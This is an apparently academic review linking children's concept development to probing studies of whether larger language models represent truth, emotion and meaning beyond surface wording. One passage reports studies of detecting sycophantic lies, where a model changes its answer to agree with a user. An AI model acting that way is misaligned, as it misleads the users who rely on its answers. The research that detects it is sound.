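Fisher and colleagues revised the similarity account to include such knowledge. Children now compare things by both what they see and what they remember about them. Birds and bats may seem much alike to a child who knows only that both fly, and less alike once the child learns that birds have beaks and lay eggs. A child could then make inferences based on kind without a separate concept of each kind, because things of the same kind share most of the facts the child remembers. In one study that followed children from age 4 to 5, how clearly they distinguished kinds of animals predicted their inferences better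 than general intelligence did. Sutherland (2017) argued that Fisher and colleagues' studies give little reason to prefer the revised account to accounts in which children represent the categories themselves.

Tarlowski tested whether children would reject a look-alike from a fundamentally different category. The children saw unlabelled photographs and learned about an internal feature of an animal. They then chose between a real animal that looked different and a toy replica that looked similar, and they tended to choose the real animal. They showed no general preference for real vehicles over toy ones, so they were probably not just rejecting the toy animal as a fake. The result suggests that children expect animals in particular to be alike inside, even when they look different.

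### Broad categories in infancy

If children first group things by appearance, they should learn narrow categories such as dogs, whose members look alike, before broad ones such as animals. The psychologist Jean Mandler argued that this order holds only for perceptual categories, which are based on appearance. *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* (Vonk, 2013) summarises her view that conceptual categories group things by deeper shared properties, and that infants may form broad ones, such as animals and foods, first.

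In 1993, Mandler and Laraine McDonough gave infants toy models to handle one at a time. If infants handle several toys from one category and then examine a toy from another for longer, this suggests that they notice the change. Infants of 9 and 11 months distinguished animals from vehicles, and even birds from aeroplanes with a similar outline, but not dogs from fish. In a 1996 study, 14-month-olds watched an experimenter give a toy dog a drink. The children then gave drinks to other toy animals but seldom to vehicles, which is a simple form of induction.

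Critics think visible features could explain much of this. David Rakison and George Butterworth (1998) altered the legs and wheels of toy animals and vehicles, and found that 14- and 18-month-olds grouped the toys largely by these parts. Even younger infants can form narrow categories from appearance alone. Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz reported in 1993 that infants of three to four months who had seen a series of cat photographs treated a dog as something new. This does not contradict Mandler's claim about conceptual categories, since the infants had only photographs to go on.

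The dispute about names extends to infants. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*, a review, describes studies in which infants aged 6 to 15 months saw things from one category, such as dinosaurs. Only infants who heard a phrase like "Look, it's a toma!" later looked longer at something from another category, such as a fish, than at a new dinosaur. But infants in other studies formed categories in silence, so it is unclear what the name added.

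Brain imaging has since provided evidence from younger infants. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) found areas of visual cortex that responded selectively to faces, bodies or scenes in infants aged about two to nine months. Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues (2026) scanned awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and could distinguish the categories by the patterns of activity in visual cortex. These patterns are evidence that the infant brain separates kinds of thing early, but they might reflect differences in shape or texture rather than meaning.

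Evidence from older children raises a different problem for the idea that development goes from the concrete to the abstract. Simons and Keil (1995), in *An Abstract to Concrete Shift in the Development of Biological Thought*, reported five studies of what children think is inside animals and machines. Children of all ages answered systematically and expected animals and machines to have different insides. By age 8, they seemed to have more concrete expectations and were much more accurate than preschoolers. A preschooler may thus believe that animals and machines differ inside without knowing what either contains.

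This would explain how 4-year-olds can infer that a shark breathes like other fish while knowing little biology. It would also explain why the same children apply the rule too widely, for example to weight. But an abstract expectation may be wrong or poorly organised, and telling animals from machines takes much less understanding than knowing what makes something a raccoon.

### Exact wording and gist in memory

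Inference tasks show which information children use, but not what they have stored. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, people store two traces of an experience. A verbatim trace keeps the surface details, such as the exact words, while a gist trace keeps the meaning. People form the two traces in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the stored words. They can retrieve either trace, and verbatim traces usually fade faster.

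Researchers often test fuzzy-trace theory with lists of related words. A person hears "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired", "dream" and other related words, but not "sleep", and then recalls as many as possible. In two experiments by Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995), adults falsely recalled the missing word for 40% of the lists in the first experiment and 55% in the second. According to the theory, the gist of the list makes "sleep" seem familiar, and a good verbatim memory helps a person reject it.

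Younger children are worse at connecting meanings across a list, so the theory predicts that they will make this error less often. In *Are Young Children Susceptible to the False-Memory Illusion?* (2002), Brainerd, Reyna and T. J. Forrest found that such errors were rare in young children and remained less common in early adolescents than in adults. This increase with age is specific to errors that depend on connecting meanings. In other situations, such as after misleading questions, young children often have more false memories than adults.

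Stephen Dewhurst and Claire Robinson (2004) compared errors of meaning with errors of sound when children aged 5, 8 and 11 recalled lists of words. The 5-year-olds falsely recalled more words that rhymed with a word on the list than words related in meaning. The 8-year-olds made both errors about equally often, and the 11-year-olds made more errors of meaning than of sound. Of the experiments on children described so far, this one is closest to the contrast between form and meaning in language models, because a rhyme shares only form with the original word.

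Mark Howe and others attribute the increase to stronger and more automatic associations between individual words rather than to gist. Hearing "bed" and "tired" would then activate "sleep" without the child extracting any overall theme. The standard lists also come from adults' associations, some of which young children may not have learned. Both explanations involve growing knowledge of meaning, but only fuzzy-trace theory requires a separate memory for gist.

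### When reliance on looks falls, and what happens to surface information

The age at which children stop relying mainly on looks depends on the task. Godwin and Fisher cite work in which even 2- and 3-year-olds could match things by category when no other tempting match was available. When one option is a look-alike, as when a child must match a chocolate cake to either a slice of birthday cake or a brown top hat, performance improves gradually between three and six. In inference tasks, children stop relying mainly on looks at about four or five for many familiar things and several years later for invented ones. In Asplin's study, judgments about altered animals were still changing after age ten. Competing look-alikes and unfamiliar material both delay the change, which again counts against a single switch from looks to meaning.

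Children show little sign of losing surface information as they grow up. Adults in Gelman and Markman's study still went by looks 14% of the time, and a description such as "the spotted one" influenced 5-year-olds about as strongly as younger children. Memory for exact words also improves during childhood, even as errors of meaning become more common. In *Conceptual Change and Other Varieties of Cognitive Development*, Keil (1993) proposed that some apparent changes in children's concepts are changes in which properties they consider relevant. Children may have the same ways of explaining things throughout development.

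People can nevertheless neglect surface details while reasoning about kinds. In *When Development and Learning Decrease Memory* (2004), Sloutsky and Fisher asked 5-year-olds and adults to infer which pictured animals had a certain kind of cell. They then gave a surprise memory test that included new pictures of the same kinds of animal. The children distinguished old pictures from new ones better than the adults did. Other 5-year-olds, who were first taught to infer by category, did only as well as the adults.

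Sloutsky and Fisher concluded that young children normally compare how individual items look, whereas adults identify what kind of thing each item is and ignore the other details. Chris Wilburn and Aidan Feeney (2008) disputed this, attributing much of the children's memory advantage to their looking at the pictures for longer. In any case, adults remembered the pictures well when their only task was to memorise them, so they could have stored the details they missed during the inference task.

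## Probes trained on models of several sizes

Adults can remember surface details and still ignore them when they reason about kinds of things. The closest claim about language models comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which compared three LLaMA-2 models from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). The paper states that small models mainly represent the surface of a text, while large ones also represent abstract properties, such as whether the text is true.

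### Truth and wording in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of simple true and false statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also wrote opposites of these statements by adding "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller".

The opposites matter because true statements are usually also likely text. For the plain city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the 70B model gave the text. With "not" added, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked probability instead of truth would therefore do badly on negated statements.

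The study used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to find where the models store such information. One prompt ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and the other with the true claim that Toronto is. Copying activations from the true run into the false one moved the answer towards "TRUE" at a few places, including the last word and full stop of the statement. Most of the later experiments use the activation at the full stop.

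Marks and Tegmark then plotted these activations along the two directions in which they varied most. For number comparisons, the plots differed by model size:

- In the 7B model, statements clustered by their tokens, such as whether they contained "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than".
- In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated true from false along the same direction.

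The 13B pattern is consistent with the model mainly representing whether the first number is larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. That comparison depends on what the number words mean, so the 13B model represented more than surface tokens, even though it did not mainly represent whether statements were true.

A similar progression appeared across layers within the 13B model. In early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and aligned in later layers.

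A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose activations vary along two directions at right angles, one for truth and one for close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". True statements score t on truth and false ones −t. Statements that name an associated pair score a on association and others −a. For plain statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is (2a, 2t). For negated statements it is (−2a, 2t), because the true ones name pairs that don't belong together. The cosine similarity of the two differences is

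(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

This is close to −1 if association varies much more than truth, 0 if they vary equally, and close to 1 if truth varies much more. A gradual change in the balance of the two properties can therefore produce all three patterns, even when the activations contain information about truth throughout. The plots are evidence about which property dominates. A model whose statements cluster by "eighty" may still carry readable information about truth in directions that the plot leaves out.

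### Transfer to new statements, and interventions

To test readability, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set of statements and applied them to others. Their simplest probe uses the difference between two averages:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here μ is the average activation of the true or false training statements, x is a new activation, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The method first subtracts the overall average from the activations. For new statements of the same kind as the training set, it uses σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. This accounts for overlap between truth and other properties. Logistic regression, the more common method, chooses weights that best separate the training examples, so its direction can tilt away from truth to avoid such overlap.

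Probes transferred better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with every probing method tested. The 13B model is also the one in which the two kinds of comparison separated in opposite directions, so truth could evidently be read from that model's representations even though it was not the dominant feature. Training on opposites helps because averaging (2a, 2t) and (−2a, 2t) gives (0, 2t), which cancels the association terms and leaves the truth term.

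Probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements, so the models represented something about truth beyond plausibility.

The researchers also tested whether the models use these directions. They gave a model labelled examples of Spanish translations, then a new one to label TRUE or FALSE. They added θ to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it from those of a true one. An effect of 0 means the answer did not change, and 1 means the model labelled the statement as confidently as a real statement of the other kind. The table gives results for several directions.

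| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
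| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Whether size helps depends on the probing method and the training data. With logistic regression, the effects are far larger in the 70B model. With the difference in means, the direction found from number comparisons works much better in the 70B model, but the direction found from cities works slightly worse. Part of the apparent gain from size may therefore arise because both models use such a direction but logistic regression finds it better in the 70B model.

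The last row is a reason for caution about the others, because the direction for likely text substantially changed the 13B model's answers despite being a poor guide to truth. All of these tests used Spanish translations, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so a direction that only made a statement seem more plausible could have had much the same effect as a truth direction. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would help distinguish the two.

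### Truth probes in newer models

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that earlier truth probes failed on statements with "not". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggested that these failures came from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured the probes with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

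The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B and on four in Llama-2-13B. They transferred on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. Within each generation, they transferred on more topics in the larger model. But the newer 8B model matched the older 13B one, so size cannot be the only cause. Bao and colleagues also set a low standard, counting any score above 0.5 as a success.

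Each of these results comes from one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 in the 8B models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, a probe separated true city statements from false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, the same kind of probe scored close to 0 on negated statements, ranking nearly every false one above the true ones. It transferred well only from the middle layers on.

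Poulis and colleagues also separated a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not" from one that tracks truth either way. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the general direction explained more. Layer 12 is therefore in the middle of this change, so a later layer might have given the 8B model a better result in Bao's comparison. Some of the difference between sizes may come from how far each model had gone through the change by the chosen layer.

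Model size did not help probes transfer to harder statements. Transfer was poor in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, which ranged from 2B to 9B parameters. A probe trained on statements about whether two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements about how many of five listed cities are in it. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different form. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the difficulty.

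Truth probes trained on larger models also differ in how well they generalise across kinds of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five types of statement: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but mostly failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues concluded that the model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two.

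Model size had little effect on their results for sycophancy. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8B and the 70B base models. The further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant lowered the scores to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model.

The least favourable evidence for large models comes from altering the wording of statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, changed the word order or translated the statements, then trained new probes on the altered versions. In all ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like what the model had probably seen in training. Among Llama models from 1B to 70B, the decline was no slower in the larger models and may have been faster. These results compare rates of decline, so a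 larger model could lose more and still score higher on altered text.

The evidence that size helps is therefore strongest for transfer between a statement and its negation. Larger models' representations of truth depend less on the word "not", and so less on surface form, but these models still lack a single representation of truth that holds across every change of task and wording.

### Emotion without emotion words

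*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) addressed surface features more directly by removing the words that a probe might rely on. Earlier studies of emotion in language models had used texts with phrases like "I was devastated", so a probe for sadness could have been detecting just the word "devastated". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion only through the situation. In one, a table is set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn beside a photograph.

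The scenes covered eight emotions, each in three subject areas, so that a probe could not identify grief just by detecting bereavement. For comparison, Keeman used 80 crowdsourced texts with emotion words and 96 neutral scenes. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the best scores for telling the eight emotions apart, and the scores for probes trained on one set of texts and tested on the other.

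| Model | With emotion words | Without | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-trained | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |
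| Gemma 9B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |

By Keeman's figures, scores were 4.6% to 6.7% lower without emotion words at 1B, and 1.1% to 1.9% lower at 8B and 9B. Probes trained on texts with emotion words also transferred better to scenes without them as model size increased. Transfer in the other direction did not improve with size, and the best score was at 1B. Small models apparently contain much the same information about emotion as larger ones, but a probe trained on texts with emotion words relies more on those words in a small model.

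Probes could tell whether a text was emotional at all in models of every size, with scores that round to 1.00 even without emotion words. To check that the probe was not just detecting vivid writing, Keeman wrote 24 neutral scenes with as much sensory detail as the emotional ones. The probe gave the neutral scenes an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, against 0.999 for the emotional scenes. Scores peaked between layers 3 and 6 in all six models. Because the larger models have more layers, their peaks came earlier relative to their total depth, but not at earlier layer numbers.

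The two sets of texts differed in more than emotion words. Members of the public wrote one set and a single psychologist wrote the other. No independent readers confirmed which emotion each scene conveyed. In four of the six models, activations clustered more by set than by emotion. The exceptions were the instruction-trained Llama 8B and the base Gemma 9B, so the larger models were split evenly. Probes could therefore identify emotion almost perfectly even when the activations were not organised mainly by emotion.

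Keeman found a clearer difference by switching off the attention part of one layer at a time and counting how often this cut accuracy by more than 20%. In the instruction-trained 1B model, this happened for 1 of 16 layers when emotion words were present and for 12 when they were absent. In the 8B version the counts were 0 and 1, and in both Gemma models they were 0. The 1B model seems to have needed most of its layers to recognise an emotion without an emotion word. But one layer is a larger share of a 16-layer model than of a 42-layer one, so some of the deeper models' extra robustness would follow from having more layers.

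Keeman describes a shift, as models get larger, from fragile processing that depends on particular words to sturdier processing that doesn't, and compares it to development, but only as an analogy. The closest parallel in children is probably the shift from making inferences based on a thing's name and appearance to making them based on knowledge of the thing itself. However, "devastated" has an emotional meaning, so a model that relies on it is taking a shortcut that uses the word's meaning as well as its form.

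### Relations and analogies

Gentner's relational shift suggests a different test, which is whether larger models are better at representing relations between things. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, compared a Llama model of 3B parameters and 28 layers with one of 70B and 80 layers. The probes looked for three levels of information:

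- Features of one item, such as whether an apple is edible.
- Relations between two items, such as whether a church and an organ are related, or whether an animal would eat a food.
- Analogies among four items, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

The hardest false analogies used the same words as true ones but with the last two swapped, so the probe could not tell them apart by vocabulary alone. For the question about food, Bogdan trained the probe on plant-eating animals and tested it on meat-eaters, or the reverse. This prevented it from learning that certain foods always go with "yes".

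The 70B model did about as well as the 3B model on simple relatedness and better on food and the hard analogies. A relational shift would produce this pattern, but the 70B model may just be better at any difficult task. It also came from a later release and had instruction training, which the 3B model may not have had.

The layers where this information appeared followed a less orderly pattern. In the 3B model, features of single items were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. This fits the common view that a model builds more abstract representations layer by layer. In the 70B model, relations and analogies were easiest to read in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33, with a dip in between. The second peak is at about the same relative depth as the 3B model's only peak for relations, while the early peak has no counterpart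 in the 3B model.

Bogdan offers several explanations and calls them speculative. The level of abstraction may rise, fall and rise again, or the model may have one sequence of steps for short phrases and another for wider context. A further experiment suggests that context plays some role. When about 100 words of unrelated text followed the items, information about the items was easiest to read near the second peak. The deeper layers may therefore store compressed details of earlier text as well as abstractions, so a layer that scores higher on relations is not necessarily more abstract.

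Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *The Birth of Knowledge* and found that features for particular subjects appeared at certain points in training and at certain model sizes. Some semantic features also became active again in later layers, so comparing a small and a large model at the same relative depth could measure one where these features are most active and the other where they are less active.

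Stories are a harder test of relations, and closer to Gentner's experiments with children. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find stories that illustrate the same proverb among others that only seemed similar. On a scale where 1 means every match ranks first, probes on Llama 3 models scored about 0.35. Asking the models directly also gave about 0.35, at both 1B and 8B. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when asked directly, but their developers do not publish parameter counts, so their higher scores can't be attributed to size alone.

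### Whether spelling fades as models grow

If larger models rely less on surface features because they store less information about them, probes for those features should do worse in larger models. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested this for spelling in 16 models from seven families, with 0.6B to 14B parameters. They probed for properties such as a word's last letter in two settings. In the first, they put the word in a sentence without asking about it and read the activations at the word. In the second, they asked the model for the letter and read the activation where its answer would begin.

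Every model stored a word's first, last and most frequent letters at the word's position, and about 70% of this information was already in the embedding. The amount stored there did not change reliably with model size. But when the prompt asked about spelling, larger models had more of the answer at the prompt's final position, and this increase occurred only in the later half of the layers. For the last letter, the probe score at the final position exceeded a baseline predicted from simple facts about the word by 0.26 in the smallest model and 0.43 in the 14B model. At the word's position, the score exceeded the baseline by 0.31 and 0.34.

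Larger models thus keep the surface information and make more of it available when a task needs it. This resembles the finding that adults remember pictures well when asked to memorise them. Any shift towards meaning would have to be a change in what a model uses by default, because the surface information remains.

### What a probe score leaves open

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. McGovern and colleagues also probed for parallel phrases in sermons, and the best probe on the 1B model scored 0.93. Parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a rule based only on the distance between phrases scored 0.98. Acharya and colleagues found that most of their models counted letters no better than a baseline that used simple facts about the word. Words that contain the same letter three times tend to be long, so word length alone partly predicts the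 count.

Examples with misleading wording can show how much of a probe's score comes from surface cues. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified which capabilities a request called for in 94% of ordinary cases, but in only 60% of cases where the wording suggested the wrong answer. A classifier that only counted words fell from 83% to 39%. The model's activations therefore contained more information than word counts, but the original 94% evidently depended partly on wording.

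Researchers also need to know whether the probe has learned the task by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task that gives each word a random label, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. A much higher score on the real task than on the control task suggests that the information comes from the model. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be. Bao and colleagues used a model with random parameters as another control. Truth probes scored 0.50 to 0.58 on it, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

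Comparing sizes makes this problem worse. Keeman's probes had 2,048 numbers per activation in the 1B model and 4,096 in the 8B model, but only 12 scenes per emotion in both. In one of its checks, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly compressed each activation to 64 numbers before training the probe. Doing this for every model would help by giving probes on small and large models the same number of weights.

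Scores near the maximum also make it hard to compare models of different sizes. A perfect score at every size, such as Keeman's for detecting emotion, cannot show whether larger models represent the property better. Acharya and colleagues found that the gap between a probe's score on last letters and the score of the model's own answers shrank from 0.42 in the smallest models to 0.01 in the largest. Much of the gap closed because the probe already scored 0.99 or above and had little room to improve. On a logarithmic scale that spreads out scores near 1, the trend was no longer statistically significant. The same check isn't possible for Keeman's larger models, because their scores with emotion words round to 1.000.

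With only a few models, an apparent trend can also arise by chance. If size had no effect, three scores would still rise in order of size one time in six, and two scores would do so half the time. Acharya and colleagues got more data points by testing several model families and checked that the growth also held within families, though they caution that related models are not independent evidence.

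Interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, which control tasks cannot. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe did equally well at every layer of a 7B model, but only interventions in a small part of the network changed the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues found that intervening with most specialised truth directions made an 8B model slightly better at preferring correct answers, while intervening with the general direction made it slightly worse. The direction that best detects truth across subjects may therefore not be one the model uses to answer questions.

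Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on models with 7B to 9B parameters in which adding a direction to the activations changed the output in 5 of 72 cases where three different methods had failed to read the answer from the activations. A failed probe on a small model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the property.

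Interventions also need careful interpretation. Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on scenes without them. Copying from a text with a different emotion from the scene's succeeded in all 17 cases, more often than copying from a text with the same emotion. Keeman concluded that the activations carry a general signal that something emotional is happening, which helps the model recognise the emotion in the scene. But Keeman defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the copied text. By that definition, the result would mean that the activations carry a particular emotion. Reporting how often the model named each of the two emotions would show which interpretation is right.

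## Tests that keep the meaning and change the wording, script or language

A probe learns its task from examples, so its score depends on those examples as well as on the model. Researchers can avoid training a probe by giving a model matched inputs and comparing its internal states or answers. Some tests paraphrase or translate the input, which changes its form but keeps its meaning, and a model that relies on meaning should respond similarly to both versions. Other tests make a small edit that changes the meaning, such as adding "not", and the model should respond differently.

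### Measuring overlap between sets of features

Several of these studies use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. Jaccard similarity measures how far two such lists agree:

J(A, B) = number of features active in both / number active in at least one

Suppose one sentence activates features 1 to 6 and its paraphrase activates features 3 to 8. The two sentences share four features, and eight are active in at least one sentence, so J is 4/8, or 0.5. A score of 0.5 here means that each sentence shares two-thirds of its six active features with the other.

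The score also needs a baseline, because some features respond to almost any text, or to any text in a certain language. If features 3 and 4 respond to everything, an unrelated sentence that activates 3, 4 and 9 to 12 still scores 2/10, or 0.2. Studies therefore compare pairs that share a meaning with pairs that do not.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian speakers use the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets interchangeably, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. A sentence can therefore change script without changing its meaning or wording. The two versions share no tokens, so a model starts from different embeddings for each.

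Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each of the 30 test sets had an original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all written in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Karne recorded which of 65,536 autoencoder features were active at the last token, in three or four layers of each model. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity, combining the two directions or scripts where Karne lists them separately.

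| Pair of sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian, same sentence, different script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Serbian, paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Serbian, paraphrase, different script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Serbian, unrelated, different script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| English, paraphrase | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
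| English, unrelated | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

A sentence's similarity score with its own version in the other script exceeds its score with an unrelated sentence in that script by 0.08 in the smallest model and 0.44 in the largest. The same-sentence score rises by 0.15 and the unrelated score falls by 0.21, so the fall accounts for about 58% of the widening. The split depends on the scale. If both sentences activate equally many features, the proportion they share rises from about 67% to 79% for the same sentence and falls from 59% to 35% for unrelated ones, so the fall accounts for two-thirds of the change. On both scales, the larger models differ from the smaller ones more in keeping unrelated sentences apart than in bringing the two scripts together.

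Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than paraphrasing does, which is true on average over the five models but not for each one. In the 270M model, changing the script lowers overlap more than paraphrasing does (0.50 against 0.61). The two effects are nearly equal at 1B, and paraphrasing has the larger effect from 4B upwards. Script and wording are both surface features, so as the models get larger they become less sensitive to one surface feature, script, and apparently more sensitive to another, wording.

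When script and wording both change, overlap stays between 0.46 and 0.49 at every size. Karne suggests that larger models match content across scripts better but also respond more to the exact choice of words, and that these effects cancel out. The other rows fit this explanation. Putting a paraphrase in the other script lowers overlap by a further 0.12 in the smallest model and only 0.03 in the largest. But overlap between paraphrases in the same script is 0.11 lower in the largest model than in the smallest, which offsets the gain from better matching across scripts.

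The second half of the explanation is less certain than the first. Overlap between unrelated sentences falls even more than overlap between paraphrases, so larger models may have more specific features of every kind. Paraphrases also seldom mean exactly the same thing. Karne notes that finer features might detect small differences between them that a smaller model misses, which would make the larger model more sensitive to meaning.

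In the English rows, paraphrases score 0.28 higher than unrelated sentences in both the smallest and the largest model. In Serbian, within one script, that gap grows from 0.13 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the largest. The largest model therefore separates meanings in Serbian about as well as the smallest does in English. Much of the growth with size here may reflect better knowledge of Serbian rather than a general preference for meaning, which is similar to the knowledge explanation of the shifts in children.

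The study also doesn't isolate size, because Google trained the Gemma 3 models on different amounts of text. But the 1B model was trained on a third as much text as the 270M model and scored higher across scripts, so the amount of text cannot explain the whole trend. With 30 sets of sentences and one model family, the result is best taken as good evidence that script matters less in larger Gemma models, but not as evidence that wording matters less.

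### The same features in several languages

Translation changes script, vocabulary and grammar together. In a study described in its Transformer Circuits Thread series, Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model on paragraphs about many topics in English, French and Chinese. The researchers listed every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph and calculated the Jaccard similarity between translations at each layer. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages.

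Features near the start and end of the models were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model did. The increase was especially large between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. English and French share an alphabet and many spellings, so even a model that relied on spelling could share features between them. The larger increase for languages without a common alphabet is consistent with Karne's result for script.

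The researchers also tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the shared features. They asked for the opposite of "small" in the three languages, then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a suitable synonym in each language, although the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength. This is evidence that the model depends on meaning, but only for the larger model. English still had a special role, since the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations.

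Two models cannot establish a trend, and they may differ in more than size. The measure may also be flawed, because Anthropic's researchers later noticed that overlap between translations rose with the length of the text. Longer texts give more chances for stray activations, or for features that track only position, to appear in both lists. The overlap could also rise because a model builds up a fuller representation of the content as it processes more of the text.

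Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2025) describes a check in which researchers compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then only the last sentences. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so stray activations should affect both alike. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in matching paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. Both results favour the fuller-representation explanation. Karne found the same pattern as model size increased, with related texts becoming more alike and unrelated ones less alike. The researchers present the check as preliminary. It concerns text length, so it does not show whether differences between the two models' feature dictionaries affected the original comparison.

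Size had less influence in other model families. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded five models solving the same mathematics problems in six languages. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six and measured what share of its 128 active features were the same in two languages. Gemma 3 4B shared 87% to 96%, depending on the layer, while Llama 3.2 3B shared 4% to 6%. In two Qwen3 models, with 1.7B and 4B parameters, the overlap rose almost identically, from 11–15% in the earliest layers tested to 50–62% in the deepest. Family made far more difference than size, though the range of sizes was narrow.

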